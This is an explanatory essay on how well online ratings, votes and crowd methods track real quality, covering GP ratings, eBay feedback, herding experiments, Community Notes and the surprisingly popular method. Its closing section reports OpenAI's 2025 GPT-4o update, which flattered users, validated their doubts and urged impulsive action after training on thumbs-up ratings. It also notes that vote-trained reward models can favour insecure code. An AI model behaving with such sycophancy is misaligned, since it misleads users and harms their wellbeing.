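The researchers' other findings suggest why skill is so hard to see. Patients of the better GPs were less likely to die of diseases that are treatable if caught early, and they had fewer urgent care visits and consultations. A patient whose GP prevents a stroke will never know it, and may even feel neglected if the GP asks to see them less often.

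Noise in the survival measure may partly explain the lack of any relationship. In the February 2025 version, Ginja and colleagues report that a GP one standard deviation better raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by 15.7 percentage points. That is too large to take literally, because the typical person over 55 has a much smaller risk than that of dying within two years. Some of the measured variation between GPs is probably chance, since several patients may happen to die after a doctor takes over a small group. The findings on treatable diseases and urgent care suggest that the measure also contains real information, so a strong relationship would probably still have been visible.

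In *Can your doctor save you*, a plain-language summary, Ginja, Riise and colleagues describe the tools patients have for choosing a doctor as "misleading or irrelevant". For the online ratings, "irrelevant" fits the evidence better than "misleading", but only when it comes to survival. Patients may still learn a lot from the ratings about whether a GP answers the phone and explains things well.

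### What patients and students can judge

As Hays argues, patients are the best source of information on whether the doctor explained things clearly, whether the staff were polite and how long the wait for an appointment was. A reviewer with access to the medical records would know less about most of these than the patient. Students are similarly well placed to say whether the lecturer turned up prepared, whether they could follow the explanations and how much work the course took.

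The wording of the question matters too. Quinn reports on a University of Bristol study of 4,573 patients who had seen 150 doctors at 27 English practices. Questions about specific experiences, especially getting an appointment, measured the performance of practices and doctors better than questions about general satisfaction did. Answers also varied with patients' characteristics, so a practice's score partly depends on whom it serves.

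Patients can't easily judge whether a scan was necessary or whether the doctor missed an early sign of cancer, and students can't easily judge whether a calculus course will help with aeronautical engineering two years later. Asking about specific experiences doesn't solve this. At Bocconi, students gave lower marks for both clarity and overall quality to the teachers who helped them most in later courses, though they may have been right about which lectures were easier to follow. Four of the five questions in Fenton's survey were also about things patients can observe for themselves, and patients who gave favorable answers to them did not live longer.

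## Changes to how ratings are collected and averaged

Designers of a rating website can change whom they ask, what they ask and how they combine the answers, but they can't make patients better at judging a diagnosis. They have proposed remedies for several faults, including averages based on only a few votes, unhappy buyers who don't leave ratings, and voters who copy earlier voters. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies against evidence other than more ratings.

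### Ranking items with few votes

In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) criticised two common ways of ranking items by votes. One is to subtract the negative votes from the positive ones, as Stack Overflow does. An item with 5,500 positive votes and 4,500 negative ones then ranks above an item with 600 positive votes and 400 negative ones, by 1,000 to 200, although a larger share of voters liked the second item. The other is to use the percentage of positive votes, which ranks an item with two positive votes out of two above one with 100 out of 101.

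Miller's solution is to rank items by the lower end of a confidence interval. The votes so far are a sample of the votes that the item would get if everyone voted, and the interval is the range of true percentages that fit the sample reasonably well. Miller used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of positive votes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The lower bound should exceed the true share about one time in 40.

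For an item with five positive votes out of five, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 1.77, so the bound is 0.57. For an item with 90 positive votes out of 100, the top is 0.857 and the bottom is 1.038, so the bound is 0.83. The second item ranks higher, although its percentage of positive votes is lower. When every vote is positive, the formula simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so a new item with only positive votes would need 19 of them to overtake the second item.

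The method can be too cautious. Miller's item with 600 positive and 400 negative votes has a bound of 0.569, so it ranks just above the item with five positive votes and no negative ones, which has a bound of 0.566. Five positive votes are weak evidence, but they still suggest a better item than one that 40% of voters disliked. If the site lists a new item with so few votes far down the page, few people will see it, and it may never get the votes it needs to rise.

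*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) proposes a more flexible approach that starts from a prior belief about an item nobody has rated yet. In the simplest version, the site adds the same imaginary votes to every item. If it adds ten votes, eight of them positive, a new item with five positive votes out of five scores 13/15, or 0.87. That is below the item with 90 out of 100 (0.89) but well above the one with 600 out of 1,000 (0.60). The result depends on how many imaginary votes the site adds.

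Miller says Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted the 2009 method, but offers no test of whether it ranks better items first. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2011), in *How to count thumb-ups and thumb-downs?*, pointed out flaws in popular ranking methods and recommended two techniques from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Talton and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Sort by Ratings?*, asked 4,000 online workers to rank items from their ratings. That study examined how people interpret ratings, and the workers' preferred order could also be wrong.

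Even without a test, ranking items by the lower confidence bound of their average rating clearly keeps those with two lucky votes off the top of the list. The method ranks the noisiest averages lower but doesn't remove their noise. Any gain in accuracy is probably modest where items already have many ratings.

### Counting the buyers who say nothing

Miller also noticed that many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it. A site could therefore divide the positive ratings by the number of purchases or views instead of the number of ratings.

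Missing ratings are a serious problem on eBay. Hui and colleagues note that buyers are less willing to rate a bad experience than a good one. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, cite Nosko and Tadelis's findings that more than 90% of the eBay sellers they studied had at least 98% positive feedback, and that more transactions ended in a dispute than in negative feedback. Some buyers evidently complained to eBay without leaving a bad rating.

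In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive feedback by all of the seller's transactions. Two invented sellers show the difference:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive feedback | 600 | 800 |
| Negative feedback | 6 | 12 |
| No feedback | 394 | 188 |
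| Ordinary percent positive | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Effective percent positive | 60% | 80% |

Seller B looks worse on the ordinary measure because twice as many of its buyers complained. But seller A has 206 more silent buyers. If more than about 3% of the silent buyers were unhappy, A had more unhappy buyers in total.

Nosko and Tadelis tested effective percent positive in a large experiment on eBay's search results. For a random group of buyers, eBay gave more prominence to sellers who scored high on this measure. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the usual results. This is a much better test than most redesigns have had, because it measured what buyers did rather than collecting another rating. Repeat buying still reflects satisfaction, so it can reveal faults that buyers notice, such as a parcel that never arrives, but not hidden ones, such as a smoke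 alarm that would fail in a fire.

The measure can also unfairly penalize sellers whose customers rarely leave feedback. Those customers may stay silent because they are busy, or because they buy so many phone cables that they never rate any of them. Sellers couldn't see the score in the experiment. If eBay displayed it, they would have a strong reason to pester satisfied customers for ratings.

Another approach is to collect ratings from buyers who would otherwise leave none. Garg and Johari cite an Airbnb experiment by Fradkin and colleagues in which prompting more guests to leave reviews produced more negative ones. A platform can also remove a reason for buyers to stay silent, as eBay did when it eventually stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. These changes matter because a single complaint can have a large effect. In another study that Garg and Johari cite, an eBay seller's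 first negative feedback turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. When complaints are rare and have such large effects, a seller's sales depend partly on which unhappy buyer happens to leave one.

### Votes that follow earlier votes

Confidence intervals assume that voters make up their own minds. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this assumption on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote.

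According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than to up-vote a comment without one. Those comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. The researchers assigned the fake up-votes at random, so the two groups of comments were equally good on average. The whole 25% difference is therefore error in the scores, and the researchers didn't have to measure quality to detect it.

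Fake down-votes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better, and the two cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the fake votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote. The team found little evidence that a fake up-vote attracted unusually positive voters, but found that the same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes, so at least some of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

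Fake up-votes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, and with so many topics, some of the differences could be due to chance. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked whether the site's users were unusually inclined to be positive.

Computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger later ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes for five months, their program picked a new post and randomly up-voted it, down-voted it or left it alone. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that they called for countermeasures against this kind of manipulation.

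Neither experiment tested a countermeasure. An older study comes closer by varying whether people could see others' choices at all. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split everyone else at random into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started at zero.

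The songs' popularity in the first group served as the measure of quality. This popularity was still a form of approval, but one that nobody could have copied from other listeners. It also partly reflected the bands' names, because people chose what to listen to by name, and a band with an intriguing name would have had more listeners.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than when people chose alone. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others. The researchers measured this as the average gap in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 11% of the downloads in three worlds would have gaps of 3, 6 and 9 points, an average of 6. The average gap was larger between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely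 did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a random order in a grid, with the download counts beside them. The second time, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top. Sorting by popularity made success both more unequal and harder to predict. Most review sites show such counts, which does some damage by itself, and also sort by them, which does more.

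*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the favourites. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but songs that are merely good may not recover from a bad start.

A site could therefore hide an item's score until it has enough votes, or ask people for their own rating before showing them the average. Hiding scores permanently would inconvenience users more. Anyone can look through 48 songs, but a shopper facing thousands of kettles needs some way to sort them.

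### Giving the top score a meaning

Garg and Johari tested whether different wording could make employers more selective in their ratings on the labour site where five stars had become normal. The site added an optional question to the private part of its feedback form for 90 days in the summer of 2018. It randomly assigned employers to different versions of the question, and 66,755 employers submitted feedback. Each version had six possible answers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 5.

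| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| The same question, with adjectives | Terrible | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | Worst Freelancer I've Hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| How did this freelancer compare to your expectations? | Much worse than I expected | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

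On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives. On the scales with words, no more than 35.8% were the top answer. The question was the same in the first two rows, so the wording of the answers must have caused the difference between them.

Garg and Johari think people dislike feeling dishonest. An employer can give five stars for mediocre work with a clear conscience, because that is what five stars has come to mean, but it is harder to call someone the best freelancer you've ever hired when they weren't. The scales with words also had three positive answers and only two negative ones, so an employer could be kind without choosing the most positive answer.

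Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers checked whether employers hired the same person again during the test. Employers who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a numeric five. Rehiring was therefore 31.8% more likely after the top verbal answer, although the study's introduction gives 30.8%.

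Part of this advantage is automatic. If 80.6% of freelancers get a five, employers can't rehire that group at more than 1.24 times the average rate, even if they never rehire anyone else. The numeric scale nearly reached this limit, and employers who gave less than a five almost never hired the person again. The numeric scale therefore identified failures well but couldn't separate excellent freelancers from adequate ones. With the verbal scale, rehiring declined more gradually from one answer to the next, so employers' answers could make that distinction.

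In a second check, the researchers estimated each freelancer's quality from at least three ratings by employers who had seen other versions of the question. On the numeric scale, most freelancers got high ratings whatever their estimated quality. The scale that compared them with other freelancers separated good from mediocre ones more clearly. Both checks rely on employers' opinions or decisions. In a separate exercise on Mechanical Turk, the researchers did have expert ratings of the items. They found that similar-looking scales can perform very differently, and that a designer can't tell which will work without testing them.

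The question about expectations calls for particular caution because answering it requires the same comparison that led workers in Meister and Reinholtz's experiment to give the better-paid job fewer stars. A freelancer with a modest profile could beat expectations more easily than an excellent freelancer with a long record.

The new scales might also become less informative over time. Their average scores didn't noticeably rise during the 90 days, whereas scores on a new numeric scale on the same site rose by about 0.3 stars in three months in 2007. But the site didn't use the answers for anything, and when it began publishing averages of its older private scores in 2015, employers soon became more generous. Garg and Johari found that telling employers their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score barely changed the ratings. This is mildly reassuring, though employers who weren't told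 this may have assumed that the extra question was only a test. Employers who gave many ratings also became slightly more generous on some of the scales, by roughly one point per hundred ratings.

Not every platform needs a scale that separates good from excellent. Lyft describes four stars as "OK, could have been better", which encourages passengers to give five unless something went wrong. That makes sense for a company that mainly wants to find bad drivers. Rewording a scale also can't stop sellers from buying top ratings.

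### Weighting reviewers and dates

A plain average gives every review the same weight, regardless of how careful the reviewer is or whether the restaurant has changed since. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018) developed a way to correct Yelp scores for both problems. They treat each rating as a combination of the restaurant's quality at the time, the reviewer's usual strictness, the influence of earlier reviews and random error. They estimate these parts from the pattern of ratings and calculate the restaurant's most likely current quality.

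The method corrects for strictness by adding about half a star to the ratings of a reviewer who usually gives half a star less than other people give the same restaurants. It also gives more weight to ratings from more accurate reviewers. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation of a reviewer's random errors, so a reviewer with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars should get four times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 star.

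The date of a review matters because quality changes over time. Suppose a restaurant got 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars under its old chef and has had 20 averaging 3.5 since. The plain average is 4.33. If each old review counts for a fifth as much as a new one, the average falls to 4.0, which is closer to what diners can now expect. Discounting old reviews too heavily would leave the average dependent on too few reviews, so the right rate depends on how quickly restaurants change.

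Anyone using the method also has to decide why a restaurant's scores have steadily declined. The food may have got worse, in which case the recent reviews describe it accurately. Or the restaurant may not have changed, and the early reviewers may have been the people most likely to love it, as with the prizewinning novels on Goodreads. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone.

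Dai and colleagues found that their adjusted scores used the information in reviews considerably more efficiently than the plain average. But that gain depends on their model of how people rate, so blind tastings or repeat visits would be a stronger test. Weighting reviewers by experience also has limits, since Vivino's more popular reviewers inflated their scores about as much as everyone else.

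### Errors that most raters share

All of these methods are meant to measure raters' actual opinions with less noise and distortion. None helps when most raters are wrong in the same way. If their shared error varies from item to item as much as quality does, and is unrelated to quality, the correlation between ratings and quality can't rise above 0.71 (an agreement rate of 75%), however many ratings are collected.

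The redesigns would achieve little in cases like the Stack Overflow answers that turn off certificate checks. Ranking by a confidence bound would still put a popular insecure answer near the top, because it has plenty of votes. Counting silent readers wouldn't help, since most of them were happy with code that ran. If the score were hidden, programmers could still make the same mistake independently. A scale with a more demanding top answer would lead them to judge more carefully whether the code works, but not whether it is secure.

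Weighting votes by each voter's accuracy could make the results less accurate. A site that doesn't know which answers are correct has to judge accuracy largely by whether someone's votes agree with other people's, so a security expert who votes against the popular answer looks unreliable and loses influence.

Reducing noise can also make ratings more misleading when they correlate negatively with quality. Ratings of calculus professors at the Air Force Academy had a correlation of −0.31 with students' later results. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.7, removing all their random error would change the correlation to −0.37 and lower the chance that the higher-rated of two professors was also the better one from 40% to 38%.

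## Community Notes and other methods that do not follow the majority

Two voting methods can overrule a majority when most voters make the same mistake. X, formerly Twitter, uses one of them for Community Notes, which are short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The "surprisingly popular" method asks people to vote and also to predict how others will vote, then picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

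### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors propose notes, and other contributors rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". At first a note needed 84% helpful ratings, a rule that an organised group could exploit. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced this rule.

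The algorithm treats the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict every rating:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the rater intercept is how generously one person rates. The factors represent viewpoint. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

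The algorithm has no data on raters' politics. It adjusts all its parameters to fit the ratings as closely as possible, and people who like the same notes end up with similar factors. On X, negative factors mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

The algorithm minimises

sum of squared errors + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

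The algorithm penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. For example, a note might have ratings only from left-leaning people, all with a factor of −1, whose average rating is 0.79 above μ. Any split of that 0.79 between the note's intercept and its factor would fit the ratings equally well, but the penalty is smallest when the intercept accounts for one sixth of it, or 0.13.

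After fitting the model once, the algorithm gives each note a provisional verdict. It drops raters whose ratings matched those verdicts less than about two thirds of the time, then fits the model again. In 2022 this filter and a similar one for note authors removed roughly half of the raters. The filters are meant to exclude careless people, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when others are wrong.

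A note needs a final intercept of at least 0.40 to appear. Its factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used the code X published in June 2025. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less was classed as "not helpful". Notes in between keep the label "Needs More Ratings", however many ratings they have.

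The table compares two notes rated by the same 100 people. Suppose 80 of them have a factor of −1, 20 have a factor of 1, and all are equally generous. Suppose also that μ is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues report for X's full data.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 80 left-leaning raters | 78 | 60 |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 right-leaning raters | 2 | 15 |
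| Total helpful ratings | 80 | 75 |
| Average of the two groups' approval rates | 54% | 75% |
| Note intercept | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The viewpoint term raises one group's predicted ratings by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so averaging the two groups' approval rates cancels it out. The note's intercept is that average minus μ, apart from the effect of the penalty, which is small with this many ratings. Note B reaches the threshold and appears, but Note A does not, despite having more approvals.

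### How accurate the notes are

Wojcik and colleagues showed misleading posts to random samples of Twitter users, some with a note and some without. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new type of algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a post's main claim, compared with 22% for notes that met the old 84% rule. But the team was using this survey to choose between algorithms, so the better result may have been partly luck. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, and the team did not retest the old rule. A persuasive false note could also change people's minds, so these surveys measure influence more than accuracy.

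Allen and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring quality independently in a *JAMA* study. They found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023 and checked a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs.

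This result is impressive, but volunteers can look up good evidence about vaccines. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said in Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Notes about breaking news may be less reliable.

The result also can't show how much of the accuracy is due to the voting rule. If 97% of all proposed notes were accurate, almost any rule would select accurate ones. A better test of the rule would have reviewers check shown and rejected notes on the same posts without knowing which were which.

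### Notes that never appear

Most notes are never shown to the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, of which X displayed 10.0%. X later stopped showing 30.2% of those as more ratings came in, which left about 7% of all the notes on display. Some of these removals were probably right, because later raters had noticed a mistake or the facts had changed.

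Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes that X showed peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. The share is lowest in languages with few notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and in 42 of them no note had received a helpful verdict.

One reason notes stay undecided is a shortage of raters. A note now needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team. But more raters would solve only part of the problem. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The remaining notes, about four fifths, had enough ratings,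 but their raters did not agree enough for a verdict.

Some of those undecided notes are poor or unnecessary, so the proportion that X hides is not an error rate. More worryingly, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited by Truong and colleagues, found that X never showed users the accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts it examined that had one. A true correction of a politician's claim can easily fail this way, because it also needs approval from that politician's supporters.

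Notes that do succeed often arrive after many of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours to be rated helpful after being written, but a minority of very slow notes raised the average to 21.7 hours. Those figures exclude the wait for someone to write a note. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note, and another 7.2 hours before a verdict.

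### Blocking a note on purpose

Because a Community Note needs broad agreement to be displayed, an organized group may be able to remove one by voting against it. In Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center, a journalism research group, described one such attempt. A note refuted a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra and earned a helpful rating about three hours later. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its status. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the campaign worked, because nearly a third of displayed notes eventually disappear. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by two channels.

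Truong and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many hostile raters such a campaign would need. They invented 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and 10,750 raters, copied the uneven pattern of ratings on X, and ran X's code on the simulated ratings.

Even with honest raters, the algorithm made many mistakes when the ratings had realistic gaps. In the mildest scenario, it hid 30% to 40% of the notes that deserved to appear, and in the worst, it hid more than 80%. In a small test where every rater rated every note, it hid only 1.3%. Many of the mistakes were close calls. In the mildest scenario, the notes it published were on average about 1% less helpful than those it should have published.

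Hostile raters did more serious damage. When about 20% of raters marked down every good note from one side, the algorithm hid all of that side's good notes and treated the other side's as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% hostile raters could hide nine in ten of the good notes they targeted. The filter for bad raters stopped working once there were enough of them to shift the provisional verdicts, because they then appeared to agree with the consensus.

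These percentages depend on the assumptions that the simulated attackers were a random selection of raters and marked down a target at every opportunity. Real attackers may be less thorough, but they can also concentrate on a single note, where a few dozen people could make up far more than 20% of the raters.

### Meta's version and notes by AI

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes. By July, about 70,000 contributors had written around 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published about 6%. Meta uses the same core algorithm as X, according to Truong and colleagues, but does not give researchers access to its data. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the company is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it may also replace fact-checkers.

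Since September 2025, X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting outside developers and its own team run AI programs that propose them. Only humans rate the notes. By September 2026, the number of notes reaching the public each day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a successful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

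Miller and colleagues trained parts of the Community Writer on past ratings to predict which notes people would find helpful. The program discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and deletes published proposals that get poor early ratings. The team then judged it by ratings, speed and views, none of which is an independent check of accuracy. A program trained this way will learn to make any mistake that raters on both sides tend to approve.

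Li and Bakker ran a separate AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI notes succeeded 13.07% of the time, compared with 18.02% for the human notes. But X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes. This put the AI notes at a disadvantage, because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

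In individual ratings, people liked the AI notes at least as much as the human notes, though X's published results suggested the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters gave the AI notes about 0.10 more than the human notes, while right-leaning raters gave them only about 0.01 more. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly better helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18) but were not significantly more likely to pass the threshold. Ratings can't show whether the AI notes were more accurate.

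### The surprisingly popular answer

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people say yes when asked whether it is Philadelphia, a large and historic city in the state. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover the right answer from the same people. Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of others will say yes. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

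They explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say it was. If it weren't, 60% still would. Suppose people know these percentages but not which world they live in, and both worlds seem equally likely to them before they consult their own memory.

Someone who remembers Philadelphia as the capital should then give it a chance of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and predict a "yes" vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. Someone who remembers otherwise should give it a chance of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predict a "yes" vote of 66%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% of people vote "yes", and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. The "no" answer gets more votes than predicted, so the method picks it.

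The method works in this model because nobody is certain. Every prediction falls between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote is at one end of that range. The wrong answer therefore always gets fewer votes than people predict, even if it wins. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped with the real question, because people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Only 300 of the items were distinct, because three studies used the same 50 capitals and two used the same 90 artworks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the total suggests.

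Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. With the artworks, the method corrected a bias towards low prices that majority voting makes worse. Most works are cheap, so an expert who doesn't recognise one sensibly guesses low. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a work as expensive, because the panel had predicted so few such votes.

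### When the method fails

This method can improve on a majority vote only if people can predict each other's answers. If everyone predicts a 50% split, the answer that is more popular than predicted is the majority's answer. Something close to this may have happened with the general knowledge questions, where average predictions fell between 40% and 60% for 81% of items, compared with only 22% of items in the other studies.

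Badly wrong predictions can even make the method pick the wrong answer. If the 40% who know about Harrisburg assume that most people know it too, and predict a yes vote of only 20%, the average prediction falls to about 55%. The actual yes vote of 60% is higher than that, so the method wrongly picks yes.

A minority can also know that it is a minority and still be mistaken. If 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and predict that 20% will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 5%, the average prediction is 6.5%. The theory is surprisingly popular because the actual figure, 10%, is higher. This example violates an assumption stated in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017). The evidence for an answer must reach more people if the answer is true than if it is false, though it need not reach a majority. If belief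 in the theory would be just as common either way, its popularity is not evidence of whether it is true.

People who care about the result may also lie, for example by predicting a very low vote for their favourite answer so that its actual vote looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring system that rewards honesty, which would be awkward on a website that relies on volunteers.

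*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that the original method is impractical for ranking many items because it would require a prediction for every possible order. Five products have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The paper proposes asking each person for much less, such as a prediction of which item others will put first.

X already uses a version of the idea that requires no predictions from raters. People who rate a note unhelpful can mark it as incorrect, and the algorithm estimates how likely each rater was to do so. If "incorrect" is surprisingly common among people who were unlikely to choose it, the note needs a higher score to appear or can't appear, according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025). This makes the verdict reflect accuracy a little better, though it still depends on raters noticing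 the error.

### Who has to know the truth

A majority vote is reliable if most people are more likely to be right than wrong. The surprisingly popular method can work when only a minority knows the answer, provided that people have a fair idea of how others will vote. Community Notes relies on agreement between people with opposing views rather than on finding experts. The assumption is that the two sides make different mistakes, so a claim both accept is probably sound.

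That agreement is better evidence that a note is accurate when the two sides' mistakes are unrelated. If each side independently approves 20% of false notes, both will approve only 4% of them. If they make the same mistakes, both will approve 20%, and the second side's approval adds no information. Democrats and Republicans probably get the Philadelphia question wrong about equally often, so a note calling it the capital could win broad approval. Raters also judge a note's helpfulness, which includes its tone and clarity as well as its facts.

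The Stack Overflow answers that turned off security checks would be a hard case for X's method, because the programmers who approve of them haven't noticed the danger, rather than taking one side of a political argument. The surprisingly popular method might do better if programmers were asked directly whether the code was secure, because those who know about the weakness probably expect to be outvoted. Neither method would have helped de Langhe choose a car seat, since almost none of the parents rating it had evidence of how it would perform in a crash.

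## User feedback in the training of AI assistants

AI developers were training models on community votes before ChatGPT existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models first on Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow) answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits, then on smaller and more specialised data. They scored each Stack Exchange answer by the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes and added a point if the asker had accepted it, so acceptance counted about as much as doubling the votes. A reward model trained this way will score insecure code highly if it resembles code that voters liked.

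Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones still preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, because those answers were thorough and well written. The programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they chose the human answer in most cases, so their preferences were some guide to quality.

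Those answers came from a 2023 model, and current models make far fewer programming mistakes. Training has changed too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use synthetic data based on written specifications of how a model should behave, but that human feedback remains central.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

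The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

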